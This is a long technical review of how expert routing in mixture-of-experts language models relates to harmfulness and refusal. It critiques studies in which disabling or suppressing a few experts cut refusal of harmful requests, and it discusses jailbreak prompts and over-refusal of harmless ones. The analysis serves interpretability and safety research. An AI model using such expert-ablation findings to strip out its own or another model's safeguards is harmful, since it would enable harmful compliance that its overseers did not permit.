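The word itself predicts much of the routing in OLMoE but little in gpt-oss-20b, where context matters much more. Vocabulary differences between two sets of prompts should therefore affect OLMoE's routing more directly.

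A modest vocabulary difference can produce a noticeable risk difference. Suppose a router selects an expert for 60% of chemical terms and 5% of other tokens. If chemical terms make up 10% of the harmful set and 2% of the harmless set, the expert's activation rates are 0.105 and 0.061. The risk difference of 0.044 comes entirely from word counts, and harmless chemistry questions with the same share of chemical terms as the harmful set would produce it too.

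Routing also depends on what a word means. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on pairs of sentences containing the same word. The experts selected for that word overlapped significantly more when it had the same sense in both sentences. So a router might send "kill" to different experts in a question about a computer process than in a threat against a person. The gate logits would then carry some information about harm beyond the words themselves.

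How closely routing follows subject also depends on training. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and UC Berkeley trained EMO, a model in which all the tokens of a document must choose from a shared pool of experts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*, tokens with similar routing in EMO share a subject, such as health or US politics, while those in a standard MoE model trained for comparison share a word type, such as prepositions or proper names. Harmful and harmless prompts on different subjects would probably route further apart in EMO than in the standard model, even if both models refused equally often. Architecture also matters. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that adding shared experts reduces specialisation.

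Experts selected more often for harmful prompts usually have other functions too. For each expert, *RouterInterp* takes the 20 features that best predict its selection and sorts them by meaning into about 50 clusters. The features of an expert devoted to one subject would all fall into a single cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs. Fayyaz and colleagues changed refusal by acting on a small set of experts. *RouterInterp* notes that such experiments show that these experts contribute to refusal, but not that refusal is their only function.

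Prompt routing also shows only which tokens an expert receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores OLMoE's experts separately on the tokens they receive and on the words they promote in the output. The output score rises sharply in the late layers, mostly for narrow groups of words and less for broad subjects. A late-layer expert could therefore promote the opening words of a refusal while receiving tokens from any subject, and comparing routing between prompts could miss it.

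### SAFEx: experts that recur on harmful requests

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) designed the *SAFEx* study to examine safety, using three groups of prompts. The first contains harmful requests from five public benchmarks, sampled evenly across categories such as fraud and illegal activity. The second contains the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The third contains harmless requests from two of the same benchmarks.

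For each group, they rank experts by activation rate. The counts include tokens of the model's own answer, so they reflect the wording of refusals as well as the wording of requests. To reduce the influence of particular prompts, they draw $K$ samples from the group, list the $N$ most active experts in each sample, and keep only the experts on every list:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{E}^{(k)}_{\text{top}}(X).$$

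The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method for choosing variables that are consistently useful across samples of the data. The filter is strict, since an expert that made the list in 90% of independent samples would survive ten samples only 35% of the time. But all the samples come from one pool of prompts, so the method cannot remove a bias in the pool itself, such as an excess of chemistry questions.

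Lai and colleagues then form two groups of experts:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{detect}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak}), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{control}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak}).$$

They reason that plain harmful requests and jailbreaks both contain harmful content, so experts active on both should detect it. The models refuse plain harmful requests much more often than jailbreaks, so experts active only on the plain requests should control the response.

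Disabling the control group lowered refusal of plain harmful requests in all four models. The last column gives the refusal rate of the unaltered models on jailbreaks.

| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusal before | Refusal after | Refusal on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
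| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

These are large drops for so few experts, and they depend on how the experts were chosen. Without repeated sampling, the method picked 15 experts in Qwen3, and disabling them lowered refusal by only 7 percentage points. This comparison is the closest the preprint comes to a control condition, since it compares the chosen experts with random ones only in a separate test with probes.

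The results of *SAFEx* support a weaker claim than the published abstract's conclusion that safety behaviour is "highly concentrated". With the 12 experts disabled, Qwen3 still refused 71.6% of the harmful requests, about three-quarters of its original rate, so most refusals did not depend on those experts. The models' refusal rates also fell by similar amounts, between 19.6 and 22.4 points, even though Qwen3 has 24 times as many routed experts as Mixtral.

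Lai and colleagues also argue that MoE models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Jailbreaks lowered refusal rates by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. However, the dense model uses nearly ten times as many parameters per token, which could explain the difference.

### Whether the two labels fit

Neither definition uses the harmless prompts. An expert that runs often on all kinds of text therefore enters the detection group even if a prompt's harmfulness doesn't affect how often it runs. The made-up activation rates below show this problem, with a cutoff of 0.15 for the list of most active experts.

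| Expert | Harmful | Jailbreak | Harmless | Label under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Detection |
| B | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Control |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | None |

Only Expert C distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but it gets no label. This problem may well occur in practice, because Lai and colleagues observe that routing on their harmless prompts resembles routing on their plain harmful ones. Removing the experts that also top the harmless list would be a simple improvement, and ranking by risk difference would be better.

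The control group has another weakness. An expert qualifies if it is on the list in every sample of plain harmful requests and absent from the list in at least one sample of jailbreaks, so an expert near the cutoff can qualify through chance variation in the jailbreak samples. Jailbreaks also differ from plain requests in wording, and the answers to them contain fewer refusals, so an expert that mainly processes apologetic phrases would qualify too.

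To test the detection label, Lai and colleagues trained a probe on each expert's output, averaged over the prompt's tokens, to classify prompts as harmful or benign. On held-out prompts, probes on detection experts did better than probes on five random experts from nearby positions. In their conference slides, they say this confirms that the experts encode features for detecting harm.

The probes show that the outputs contain information about harmfulness, but the hidden state that enters every expert in a layer may already contain the same information. If the averages cover only the tokens an expert processes, frequently activated experts also have an advantage, because averages over more tokens are less noisy. In a 30-token prompt, an average Qwen3 expert processes about two tokens, while one with an activation rate of 0.30 processes nine. A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen experts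 with similar activation rates.

The drop in refusal is better evidence, but it does not show that the control experts control the response. Disabling an expert that recognises harm would also make the model refuse less, because the model would no longer treat the request as harmful. Separating the two functions requires running both tests on both groups, which means also probing the control experts and measuring refusal rates after disabling the detection experts. It would also help to ask the altered model whether a request is harmful. If it answers yes but still complies with the request, the change has disabled control of the response, and if it answers no, the change has disabled detection.

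The published version adds an experiment in which fine-tuning the control group improved refusal of adversarial prompts. The three conditions trained the control group, both groups together, or all experts. None trained the detection group alone, so this experiment does not separate the two functions either. "Safety-associated experts" is a more accurate name for both groups than "detection" and "control".

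### Siddiky's comparison in Mixtral

Siddiky compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones. For each group, he averaged every expert's share of the selections in its layer and counted how many of Mixtral's 256 layer–expert pairs covered 80% of the total. The count was 174 for the harmful prompts and 176 for the harmless ones. Even routing would give 205, so both groups use most of the model.

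For single prompts the order reverses, and a harmful prompt needed about three more pairs on average than a benign one. Gradient scores show the same reversal. The harmful group needed 92 pairs and the benign group 94, but a single harmful prompt needed about six more than a single benign one. Averaging over prompts flattens the distribution, more so when the prompts use different experts, so the reversal may have occurred because the ten harmful prompts resembled one another more than the ten benign ones did. These gaps are too small and inconsistent to show that routing is more concentrated for harmful prompts.

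The averaging method can affect measured expert shares more than whether the prompts are harmful or benign. For benign prompts, the largest share of any expert is 0.276 in Siddiky's expert ranking but 0.298 in his layer analysis, which suggests that the two analyses combine prompts differently. This 0.022 difference is about three times the gap between the groups' mean top shares, which are 0.244 for benign prompts and 0.237 for harmful ones.

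Routing was most selective in layers 8–15. The busiest expert's share peaked at 0.298 in layer 15 for benign prompts and at 0.303 in layer 8 for harmful ones. It would be 0.125 if all eight experts were used equally. Even in these layers, the effective number of experts was at least 6.0 out of 8. In layers 24–31, harmful prompts spread over slightly more experts than benign ones (an effective number of 7.1 versus 6.8). The difference averaged 0.29 in those layers and about 0.08 in the rest of the model.

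Gradient scores peak at the end of the model. From the first layer to the last, the highest score in a layer rises about 93-fold for benign prompts and 120-fold for harmful ones. The scores in the last layer are higher for benign prompts, so the peak probably reflects how routing affects next-word prediction in general and has little to do with harm.

Siddiky also sorted the experts by the difference in their average shares. The difference was below his threshold of 0.05 in 216 of the 256 pairs, while 22 favoured benign prompts and 18 favoured harmful ones. Chance could produce a similar count with so few prompts. If each prompt has 30 tokens and the correlation between tokens of the same prompt is 0.1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035. Around 39 of the 256 pairs would then cross the threshold even if every expert had the same true share in both groups, close to the 40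 he found. Marbut and colleagues used 200 prompts of each kind, which would make the standard error about 4.5 times smaller if everything else stayed the same.

Siddiky then ran two suppression tests, each on 100 harmful prompts. Suppressing experts chosen by selection counts lowered the number of restricted answers from 24 to 14, and suppressing experts chosen by gradient scores lowered it from 34 to 22. He describes these as separate runs but does not say whether they used the same prompts. If they did, the number of restricted answers differed by 10 between runs even without suppression, which is as large as the first effect and nearly as large as the second. If the prompts were different, a gap of 10 is unremarkable, because two random samples of 100 would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time.

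The changes within each test are more informative, because each prompt serves as its own comparison.

| Test | Restricted to non-restricted | Non-restricted to restricted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by selection counts | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Experts chosen by gradient scores | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. The second result is hard to attribute to random variation between answers, but a systematic difference between runs could still produce it. General damage to the model is also a possible cause, because neither experiment used randomly chosen experts as a control.

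The experts that Siddiky suppressed had scored higher on benign prompts than on harmful ones. If refusal depended mainly on experts used more for harmful prompts, suppressing the benign-leaning ones should have had little effect. Either the ranking is too noisy to identify an expert's role, or refusal depends partly on experts that are common in ordinary text.

### Refused and answered questions in DeepSeek-R1

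In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by the model's response rather than by harmfulness. They asked DeepSeek-R1 756 questions of the form "What happened [time] [place]?" and sorted the answers into refusals, direct answers and answers with reasoning. R1 has 256 routed experts in each of its 58 MoE layers and selects eight per token. For each question, they counted how often the router selected each expert. They then averaged the counts for each type of response and subtracted the average for the other two types from the average for refusals.

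Only a few of the 14,848 routed experts showed a clear routing difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The expert with the largest difference was in layer 48, about four-fifths of the way through the model. Suppressing a small set of these experts reduced refusals more than suppressing random experts did.

The fixed template removes many differences in phrasing, but the questions still differ in place and date. Dahlke and colleagues plotted the questions so that those with similar routing lay close together, and refused questions about certain places and events in China formed a clear cluster. That cluster could reflect the subject as easily as the refusal. Refusals also appeared in clusters where R1 answered most questions, such as the cluster of questions about the 1980s, where R1 refused the ones about Beijing or Shanghai and answered others. The overall routing pattern therefore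 seems to follow the time and place in the question, though the use of a few experts may still correlate with refusal.

In some pairs, both prompts are about the same place. For example, R1 refused to say what happened "yesterday" at the Berlin Wall but answered the same question about 2023. Comparing only such pairs would remove the effect of place, but not of date. Zhang and colleagues match the wording more closely by pairing harmful prompts with benign rewrites that keep the same sentence structure.

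### Depth and concentration compared

These results look contradictory partly because they concern different quantities.

| Study | Model | Quantity | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiky | Mixtral | Share of the busiest expert | Layers 8–15 of 0–31, in both groups |
| Siddiky | Mixtral | Gradient score | Layer 31, in both groups |
| Siddiky | Mixtral | Gap between groups in effective number of experts | Most visible in layers 24–31 |
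| Dahlke and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Selections on refused questions minus the others | Layer 48 |
| Dahlke and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Selections when reasoning in English, compared with Chinese | Layer 4 |
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | OLMoE | Narrowness of the words an expert promotes | Late layers |

Siddiky's peak in layers 8–15 also appears with benign prompts, so it is not a safety result. The two rows that compare harmful with benign prompts, or refused with answered ones, both show a peak in roughly the last quarter of the model. Dahlke and colleagues' language comparison peaks near the start, which makes sense because many of the prompts were in different languages and the early layers work most directly on the words.

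There is little evidence that the routing difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaks in the late layers. It consists of a gap of 0.29 effective experts over 20 prompts in Mixtral and the position of one expert in R1. If the late peak held up, it would be interesting because subject alone might not predict it. The divergence that Bandarkar and colleagues measured for medical and mathematical texts peaks in the middle layers.

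The studies disagree more sharply about how concentrated safety-relevant routing is. Lai and colleagues report that a handful of experts matter greatly, and Dahlke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for R1, while Siddiky describes safety-relevant routing in Mixtral as distributed. The number of experts may explain some of the disagreement. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each must handle a wide mix of text, whereas R1 has 256 per layer, so each can have a narrower role. Dahlke and colleagues suggest that the small number of experts is also why Jiang and colleagues found no specialisation by subject in Mixtral.

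But Lai and colleagues also tested Mixtral, where disabling two of the 256 experts lowered refusal by 19.6 points. That result can be consistent with the broad routing Siddiky reported, because two experts could strongly affect refusal even if the other 254 process nearly all the tokens.

The two studies also used very different harmful prompts. Mixtral refused 70.8% of those in Lai and colleagues' test, but gave restricted answers, a broader category than refusals, to only 24% and 34% of those in Siddiky's suppression tests. If the ten harmful prompts in his routing comparison were similar, Mixtral answered most of them, and their average routing mostly reflects compliance with harmful requests.

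## Separating refusal from topic and from harmfulness

If Mixtral answered most of Siddiky's harmful prompts, comparing their routing with that of harmless prompts reveals little about refusal. The same doubt applies to any study that sorts prompts by harmfulness and treats the result as a finding about refusal. The harmful and harmless sets usually differ in subject, wording, how harmful the request appears to the model, and whether the model refuses.

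### What a harmful/harmless contrast mixes together

Wording alone is often enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the usual benchmarks. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to make this distinction from the hidden states of dense Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two benchmarks they had not been trained on.

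Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites of two benchmarks, accuracy on them rose to 83–100%, so the probes had largely learned how the benchmarks phrase their requests. The models may still represent harm internally, because a classifier uses whatever separates its training sets most easily. But gate logits come from the same hidden states, so a routing difference between two benchmarks could also reflect phrasing.

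Routing records also preserve much of the input's wording. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed input tokens from expert selections alone with 91.2% accuracy. It also finds that the current token dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones.

Comparing routing at the template markers after a request would hold the current token constant, but the subject of the request could still affect the routing. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared the routing that produced the same end-of-turn marker in a Qwen model after ten different problems. Routing records from the same problem still clustered together, with less than 5% mixing between problems.

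Even with subject and wording matched, harmfulness and refusal remain mixed, in a proportion that depends on the model. Suppose that harmfulness raises an expert's activation rate by $H$, that refusal raises it by $R$, and that the two effects add. If the model refuses a share $r_1$ of the harmful prompts and $r_0$ of the harmless ones, the risk difference is

$$\Delta = H + (r_1 - r_0)\,R.$$

Harmfulness always has a weight of 1. If the model refuses almost no harmless prompts, the weight of refusal is 0.94 for Qwen3 on Lai and colleagues' plain harmful requests, 0.71 for Mixtral on the same requests, and at most 0.34 for Mixtral on Siddiky's suppression prompts. In all three cases, an expert with $R = 0$ can still rank first.

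Marbut and colleagues reasoned that an expert responsible for much of the refusal should show a large routing difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens of each prompt. Even if they're right, a large difference doesn't show that an expert is responsible for refusal, since an expert that responds to harm or to a common subject of harmful prompts would show one too. That may be why the experts with the largest differences were poor indicators of the refusal direction in their study.

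### The four-cell design

Sorting prompts by both harmfulness and response gives four cells.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Intended refusal (HR) | Harmful compliance (HA) |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal (NR) | Intended answer (NA) |

Let $m$ be an expert's mean activation rate, or mean centred logit, in a cell. The effects of harmfulness and refusal are then

$$\text{harmfulness} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{HR}-m_{NR})+(m_{HA}-m_{NA})\big],$$

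$$\text{refusal} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{HR}-m_{HA})+(m_{NR}-m_{NA})\big].$$

Their sum is $m_{HR}-m_{NA}$, the difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. A study with only those two cells can measure the sum but not its parts. The three made-up experts below all have a difference of 0.06.

| Expert | HR | HA | NR | NA | Harmfulness effect | Refusal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
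| A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Expert A's activity varies with harmfulness, and expert B's varies with refusal. Expert C is more active only when the model refuses a harmful request. The two averages each show half of this effect, so they can't distinguish it from separate effects of harmfulness and refusal. The interaction, $(m_{HR}-m_{HA})-(m_{NR}-m_{NA})$, can, since it is 0.06 for expert C and 0 for the others.

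The difficulty lies in filling the cells. A well-trained chat model rarely refuses harmless requests, and those it does refuse often contain alarming words. The harmful requests it answers tend to be mild, ambiguous or disguised. Differences in wording can therefore return through the choice of examples. The best protection is to collect all four kinds of prompt within each topic and fit a regression such as

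$$\hat z_i(x) = \alpha_{i,\,\mathrm{topic}(x)} + \beta_i\,\mathrm{harmful}(x) + \gamma_i\,\mathrm{refused}(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat z_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s centred logit on prompt $x$, and both labels are 0 or 1. The coefficient $\gamma_i$ measures how much the logit changes with refusal when topic and harmfulness stay the same. A further term for the product of the two labels would capture experts like C.

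A model sampled several times on the same borderline request may refuse in some runs and answer in others, but its gate logits on the prompt are the same in every run because attention is causal. Routing can differ only once the answers do. Any correlation between prompt routing and refusal therefore has to come from comparing different prompts, which always differ in something besides whether the model refuses.

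*SAFEx* approximates half of the design by comparing plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. However, the models refused about half of the jailbreaks, so its "answered" group also contains refused requests. The paper also has no group of refused harmless requests.

### Whether models encode harmfulness and refusal separately

Most of the evidence comes from dense models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four cells with Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the request and at the last of the template markers that follow it. At each position, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests ($\mu_{HR}$) and of answered harmless ones ($\mu_{NA}$). They then scored the other two cells by which average they resembled more:

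$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{HR}) - \cos(h, \mu_{NA}).$$

At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests it refused resembled harmless ones it answered. At the last template marker, the hidden states grouped by refusal instead.

To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, moving the hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed replies from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated this test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Moving along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in the dense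 Qwen2.5-14B. An initial effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the shift and added a random direction as a control.

The separation is also less clear for single prompts than for averages. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a classifier, it flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. The harmful-answered cell therefore mixes requests that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway with requests that it does not represent as harmful.

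The harmfulness and refusal directions may also separate only at some depths. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computed both for Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20–28. This divergence alone could be an effect of token position. But *HARC* also derived a refusal direction from refused and compliant continuations, which reduces differences in the content of the request. At layer 27, this direction aligned with the refusal direction from the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to both harmfulness directions. If an MoE model behaves the same way, averaging over layers would mix layers where harmfulness and refusal are separate with layers where they are not.

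Hidden states can cluster more strongly by task than by refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis with harmless, sensitive or harmful content. The hidden states were scored from −1 to 1 on how tightly they cluster. Clustering by task peaked at 0.45 in layer 12, whereas clustering by response within a task peaked at 0.17 in a later layer. Over-refused requests stayed in the cluster for their task rather than grouping with the refused harmful requests.

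Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal and harmful refusal lie along different directions, partly because the cosine between them was only 0.41 at layer 17. But they used three of the four cells. In the notation above, their over-refusal direction is NR minus NA, while their harmful-refusal direction is HR minus NA, which mixes harmfulness with refusal. A single shared refusal direction could also give a cosine of 0.41, if harmfulness shifted the hidden state at a right angle to that direction and 2.2 times as far as refusal did. Their finding that over-refusal directions vary by task supports their conclusion better. They also found that a probe could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the first layer, but they warn that it may have relied on differences in wording.

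There is less evidence for MoE models. Reblitz-Richardson studied gpt-oss-20b alongside three dense models. The harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken at a later token position. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977 after standardisation, because the prompts that define them overlap. In the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before its answer, the cosine was 0.49. The apparent separation between harmfulness and refusal therefore depends heavily on the token position and on the prompts that define each direction. These results are correlations in the hidden state, and the study did not measure expert routing.

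Reblitz-Richardson also shows a way to make an MoE model produce refusals of harmless requests, which are hard to obtain. Starting gpt-oss's reasoning with an analysis that finds fault with the request made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested. This changes the response while keeping the request fixed, but seven cases are too few for a study of routing.

Harmfulness and refusal can be separable in the hidden state but not in the gate logits. The router matrix discards most directions in its input, so two perpendicular shifts in the hidden state can change the logits in similar ways, or one of them can leave the logits unchanged. Determining whether gate logits distinguish harmfulness from refusal therefore requires measuring routing.

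### The three routing probes in RARE

Zhang and colleagues made such measurements with three controlled comparisons. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same comparisons, with identical values, a few months earlier. The papers share four authors, so they count as one body of evidence rather than a finding and its replication.

#### Refusing and complying with one request

Zhang and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and paired each with a refusal and a compliant answer. They ran the model on both with teacher forcing and compared routing on the continuation tokens. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

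| Model | Divergence: refusal and compliance, same request | Divergence: refusals of different requests | Overlap: refusal and compliance, same request | Overlap: refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the response moved the divergence 18% as much as changing the request did in gpt-oss and DeepSeek, but only 4% as much in Qwen3. The overlap figures rank the models differently. In Qwen3, an average of 0.82 of the top eight experts in each layer changed with the response and 1.29 changed with the request, a ratio of 64%. The ratio is 3% in gpt-oss and 7% in DeepSeek. Of the three models, Qwen3 therefore supports Zhang and colleagues most strongly by one measure and least strongly by the other.

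The pairs with different responses also diverged surprisingly little, far less than the pairs of refusals. The formula works position by position, so it compares the opening words of a refusal with those of a compliant answer. Different words should route differently, at least in the early layers, while refusals of different requests often share stock phrases. Perhaps the request influences these models' routing much more than the current word does, or perhaps the refusal and the compliant answer restate much of the same request. A layer-by-layer plot would help to distinguish these explanations, since current-word effects should be strongest near the input.

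#### Ordinary tasks with a refusal-inducing prefix

To keep harmful content out of the comparison, Zhang and colleagues put a fixed prefix designed to induce a refusal before coding and translation requests, then compared routing on the words of the original request.

| Comparison | Divergence | Expert overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with and without the prefix | 0.0098 | 7.04 |
| Translation, with and without the prefix | 0.0346 | 7.68 |
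| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.3379 | 2.93 |
| Coding and translation, both without it | 0.4149 | – |

The main text of the RARE paper lists the two small values in the reverse order of its tasks, but its appendix and *RASET* both give 0.0098 for coding. Coding has the lower divergence but also the lower overlap, with nearly one of the top eight experts changing per layer on average.

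The two tasks make an extreme comparison. The coding requests come from HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and the translation requests come from a Cherokee–English benchmark. They differ in language, vocabulary and format as well as in topic, so almost any other change would look small by comparison. The prefix also lowered the divergence between the tasks from 0.4149 to 0.3379. This drop of 0.077 is larger than the shift within either task, which suggests that the prefix affects the routing of different requests in a similar way. The effect could come from an instruction about how to respond, from the refusal itself, or from shared context. Testing a prefix of the same length that asks for a polite answer would help separate these possibilities.

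#### Matched harmful and harmless requests

To vary harmful intent, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar topic and sentence structure. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became one for plans to build a beautiful city. The matched pairs had a divergence of 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones.

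The matched value is about 43% of the values for random pairs, which is still far from negligible. It also understates the difference, because matched requests often begin with the same words, and under causal attention those words must route identically. In the seven pairs that the paper prints, the shared opening covers on average 47% of the word positions that can be compared. If those pairs are typical and words are a fair stand-in for tokens, the divergence after the opening is about 0.19, not far below the value for random pairs, which share few opening words.

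But the larger figure isn't evidence that routing follows harmful intent either. Some rewrites differ in length from the originals, so the same word can fall at different positions. In the pair about a government database, "government" is the eighth word of the harmful request and the sixth of the harmless one. Some rewrites also change the topic: a question about breaking up a marriage becomes one about courtship. The right comparison would be a harmless request rewritten as another harmless request with the same number of changed words.

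This probe also cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. If the model refuses the original and answers the rewrite, the comparison is between HR and NA, and the measured difference is the sum of the two effects.

### Does routing follow topic?

Zhang and colleagues take the three probes as evidence that routing follows content, and cite steering experiments with preserved routing as further support. *RASET* draws the stronger conclusion that routing is "primarily topic-dependent rather than safety-intent-dependent". The RARE paper adds that its results do not rule out experts associated with particular behaviours.

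That qualification is necessary because a small average can hide an important change. In Qwen3, an average of 0.82 changed experts per layer adds up to about 39 changes across the top-eight lists of 48 layers. Lai and colleagues lowered the same model's refusal rate by 22 points by disabling 12 experts, so those 39 changes could easily include experts that matter to refusal. In gpt-oss the total is only about two changes, but Lai and colleagues found in Mixtral that even two experts can have a large effect. The overlap values do not show which experts changed. Fayyaz and colleagues also compare refusals with compliant answers under teacher forcing, but they rank individual experts by risk difference. Their method could find a few experts with large differences in the same data that gave Zhang and colleagues a small average.

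Averaging over tokens can hide changes in routing too. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) studied routing in software agents that generate several solutions to a programming task. The share of layer–expert pairs in use rose from 0.75 in texts under 64 tokens to 0.96 in texts over a thousand, so an average over a long text blends many routes. The paper also used routing to rank successful attempts above unsuccessful ones. Routing at selected decision tokens gave an area under the curve of 0.657, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.639 for the whole text and 0.616–0.634 for other selections of tokens. The gain is modest and comes from coding tasks, but a decision to refuse may likewise affect the routing of only a few tokens.

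The most promising tokens for studying refusal are the template markers after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states in dense models group by whether the model refuses or complies. The probes with the prefix and the matched requests average over the words of the request, so they may mostly measure routing before the response is determined. Comparing gate logits at the template markers across the four cells, with topics matched, would test refusal more directly.

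The comparison under teacher forcing covers the right tokens, but it also needs a baseline that compares two differently worded refusals of the same request. In gpt-oss, a refusal and a compliant answer differ by 0.0434. If two refusals of one request differed by 0.040, nearly all of the 0.0434 would come from ordinary variation in wording. If they differed by 0.005, most of it would come from the change from refusal to compliance, and the routing would carry a clear signal of refusal even though topic mostly determines the routing. Compliant answers need the same baseline, since they usually vary more than refusals do. The existing control cannot replace these baselines because it changes both the request and the wording of the refusal.

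## Predicting refusal from gate logits

Routing differences that come from topic make refusal harder to explain, but they can still help predict it. If a model refuses nearly every question about explosives and answers nearly every question about gardening, a router that separates the two topics predicts refusal well even if it responds to nothing else. Predicting refusal is therefore easier than explaining it, and a high score proves less. The important tests are whether gate logits on the prompt predict refusal better than the prompt's words do, and whether they add any predictive information to the hidden state. Part of the second question can be answered with linear algebra, without an experiment.

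### What a prompt can predict

If the computation is deterministic, the gate logits on a prompt $x$ are the same in every run, so they can predict the probability of refusal, $r(x)$, but not whether a particular sampled answer will be a refusal.

Even a predictor that knows each prompt's exact refusal probability $r(x)$ can't rank refused cases perfectly above answered ones if the model refuses some prompts only part of the time. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model refuses half of the prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, a predictor that knows both probabilities exactly has an AUROC of 0.90. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 it can reach only 0.70, and if every prompt has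 $r(x) = 0.5$, no predictor does better than guessing.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, removes this ceiling because each prompt then has a single outcome. But it also labels near-ties as if they were certain. If a refusal and a compliant opening are the only real candidates, prompts with refusal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get opposite labels.

Routing on response tokens can predict refusal better than routing on the prompt, because it depends on the words the model has already sampled. After "I'm sorry, but", routing would predict refusal almost perfectly, but so would the text alone. A predictor that uses response tokens should therefore be judged by how much it improves on a prediction from the text so far. The same problem affects models that reason before they answer. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a linear refusal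 probe on the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the model's reasoning. The probe was 89.19% accurate on test data from a collection of 5,234 responses, 52% of which were refusals. By that token the model may already have written that it will decline, so this accuracy isn't comparable with that of a prediction from the prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues measured a small average divergence between refusals and compliant answers, but a classifier could still predict refusal accurately if the difference is consistent.

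### Why one layer's logits cannot beat the router's input

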